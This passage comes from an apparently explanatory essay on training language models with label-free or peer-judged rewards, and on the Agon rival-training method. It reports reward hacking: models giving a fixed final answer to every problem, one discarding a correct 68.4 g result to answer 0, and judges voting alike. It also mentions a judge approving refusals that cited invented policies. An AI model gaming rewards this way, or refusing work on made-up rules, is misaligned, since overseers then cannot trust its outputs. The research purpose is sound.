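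At first this worked nearly as well as training with known answers, and the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its starting level. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which guaranteed a match.

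*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model trained on the same kind of reward. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it received the full reward both times. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards the answer it was already most likely to give to each problem, even if that answer is wrong.

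Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO was enough.
- Take the most common answers from the original model and keep them fixed during training.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the program can identify without an answer key by how often the model's answers agree.

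Win rates don't reward sameness this directly, since all the advantages are zero when every pair ties. The majority-agreement reward for judges is the closer parallel, because judges can earn it in full by always voting alike. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't settled when training without labels works, so the collapse shows a risk of such rewards, not a certain outcome.

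### What could limit the drift

Defenders of peer judging can reply that judges in a group needn't have the same blind spots, that they keep learning, and that the program can check some answers against ground truth.

Mixing models makes their errors more independent, as the panel of commercial and open models showed, but it hasn't reliably stopped exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an author's reward was the average of scores from itself and three fixed models from other families. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but the author's accuracy on school mathematics still rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. In the audit experiment, using the lower of two families' scores was worse than using one reward model. But neither test used votes, and a majority vote might resist a trick that works on only one family.

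Judges that learn could eventually stop rewarding a trick that a fixed judge would keep rewarding. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated rounds of learning from human feedback reduced exploitation, though each round helped less than the last. But such rounds usually add new preferences from outside the group, and peers judging one another don't have that outside source. A majority-agreement reward also discourages any judge from being the first to vote against a trick. The experiment with fixed answers shows that a reward that updates with the model can be less stable than one that doesn't.

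The evidence best supports checking against ground truth. This worked as a signal for when to stop self-training, and frequent audits improved the final answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* likewise bases part of its reward on a rule-based check that a judge's bias can't affect. Such checks are hard to find for essays or advice. A stronger model may not be a reliable substitute, since gpt-oss-120b approved the refusals that cited invented policies.

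### Agon: rivals without votes

*Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) trains two models as rivals on the same problems and grades their solutions against an answer key. The models share a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, and each has its own small set of additional weights. One model drafts eight solutions. The other reads a summary of each draft with the final answer removed, then writes its own solution. The models swap roles at every step.

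Apart from a small reward for the right format, the second model earns:

- 0 if its answer is wrong
- 2 if its answer is right and the draft was also right
- 3 if its answer is right and the draft was wrong.

The drafting model earns reward only for correctness and format, so it gains nothing by misleading its rival. Beliaev tested the result on 300 hard math problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
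|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23% |
| GRPO | 30% |
| Two untrained copies that read each other's attempts | 34% |
| GRPO, with a second attempt after reading its own first | 35% |
| Agon without the extra point for beating the draft | 46% |
| Agon | 61% |

The 35% is the fairest baseline because Agon also makes two attempts at each problem during the test. Reading a rival's work raised this to 46%, and the extra point for beating the draft raised it to 61%. The second gain may not come from rivalry, because the extra point also gives more weight to problems where the draft didn't help. Beliaev acknowledges that the experiments can't separate the two explanations. With a 4-billion-parameter base, the gain over GRPO shrank from 31 percentage points to 12. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter version solved 34%, compared with 24% for GRPO.

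Each result comes from a single training run, and Beliaev chose which model should draft after seeing the test scores, which favours Agon somewhat. Still, the design leaves no audience to persuade, because a wrong answer gets no reward however persuasive it is, and neither does praise for it. As it stands, Agon can't train a model to write essays, because the program has to determine whether an answer is right before it can pick a winner.
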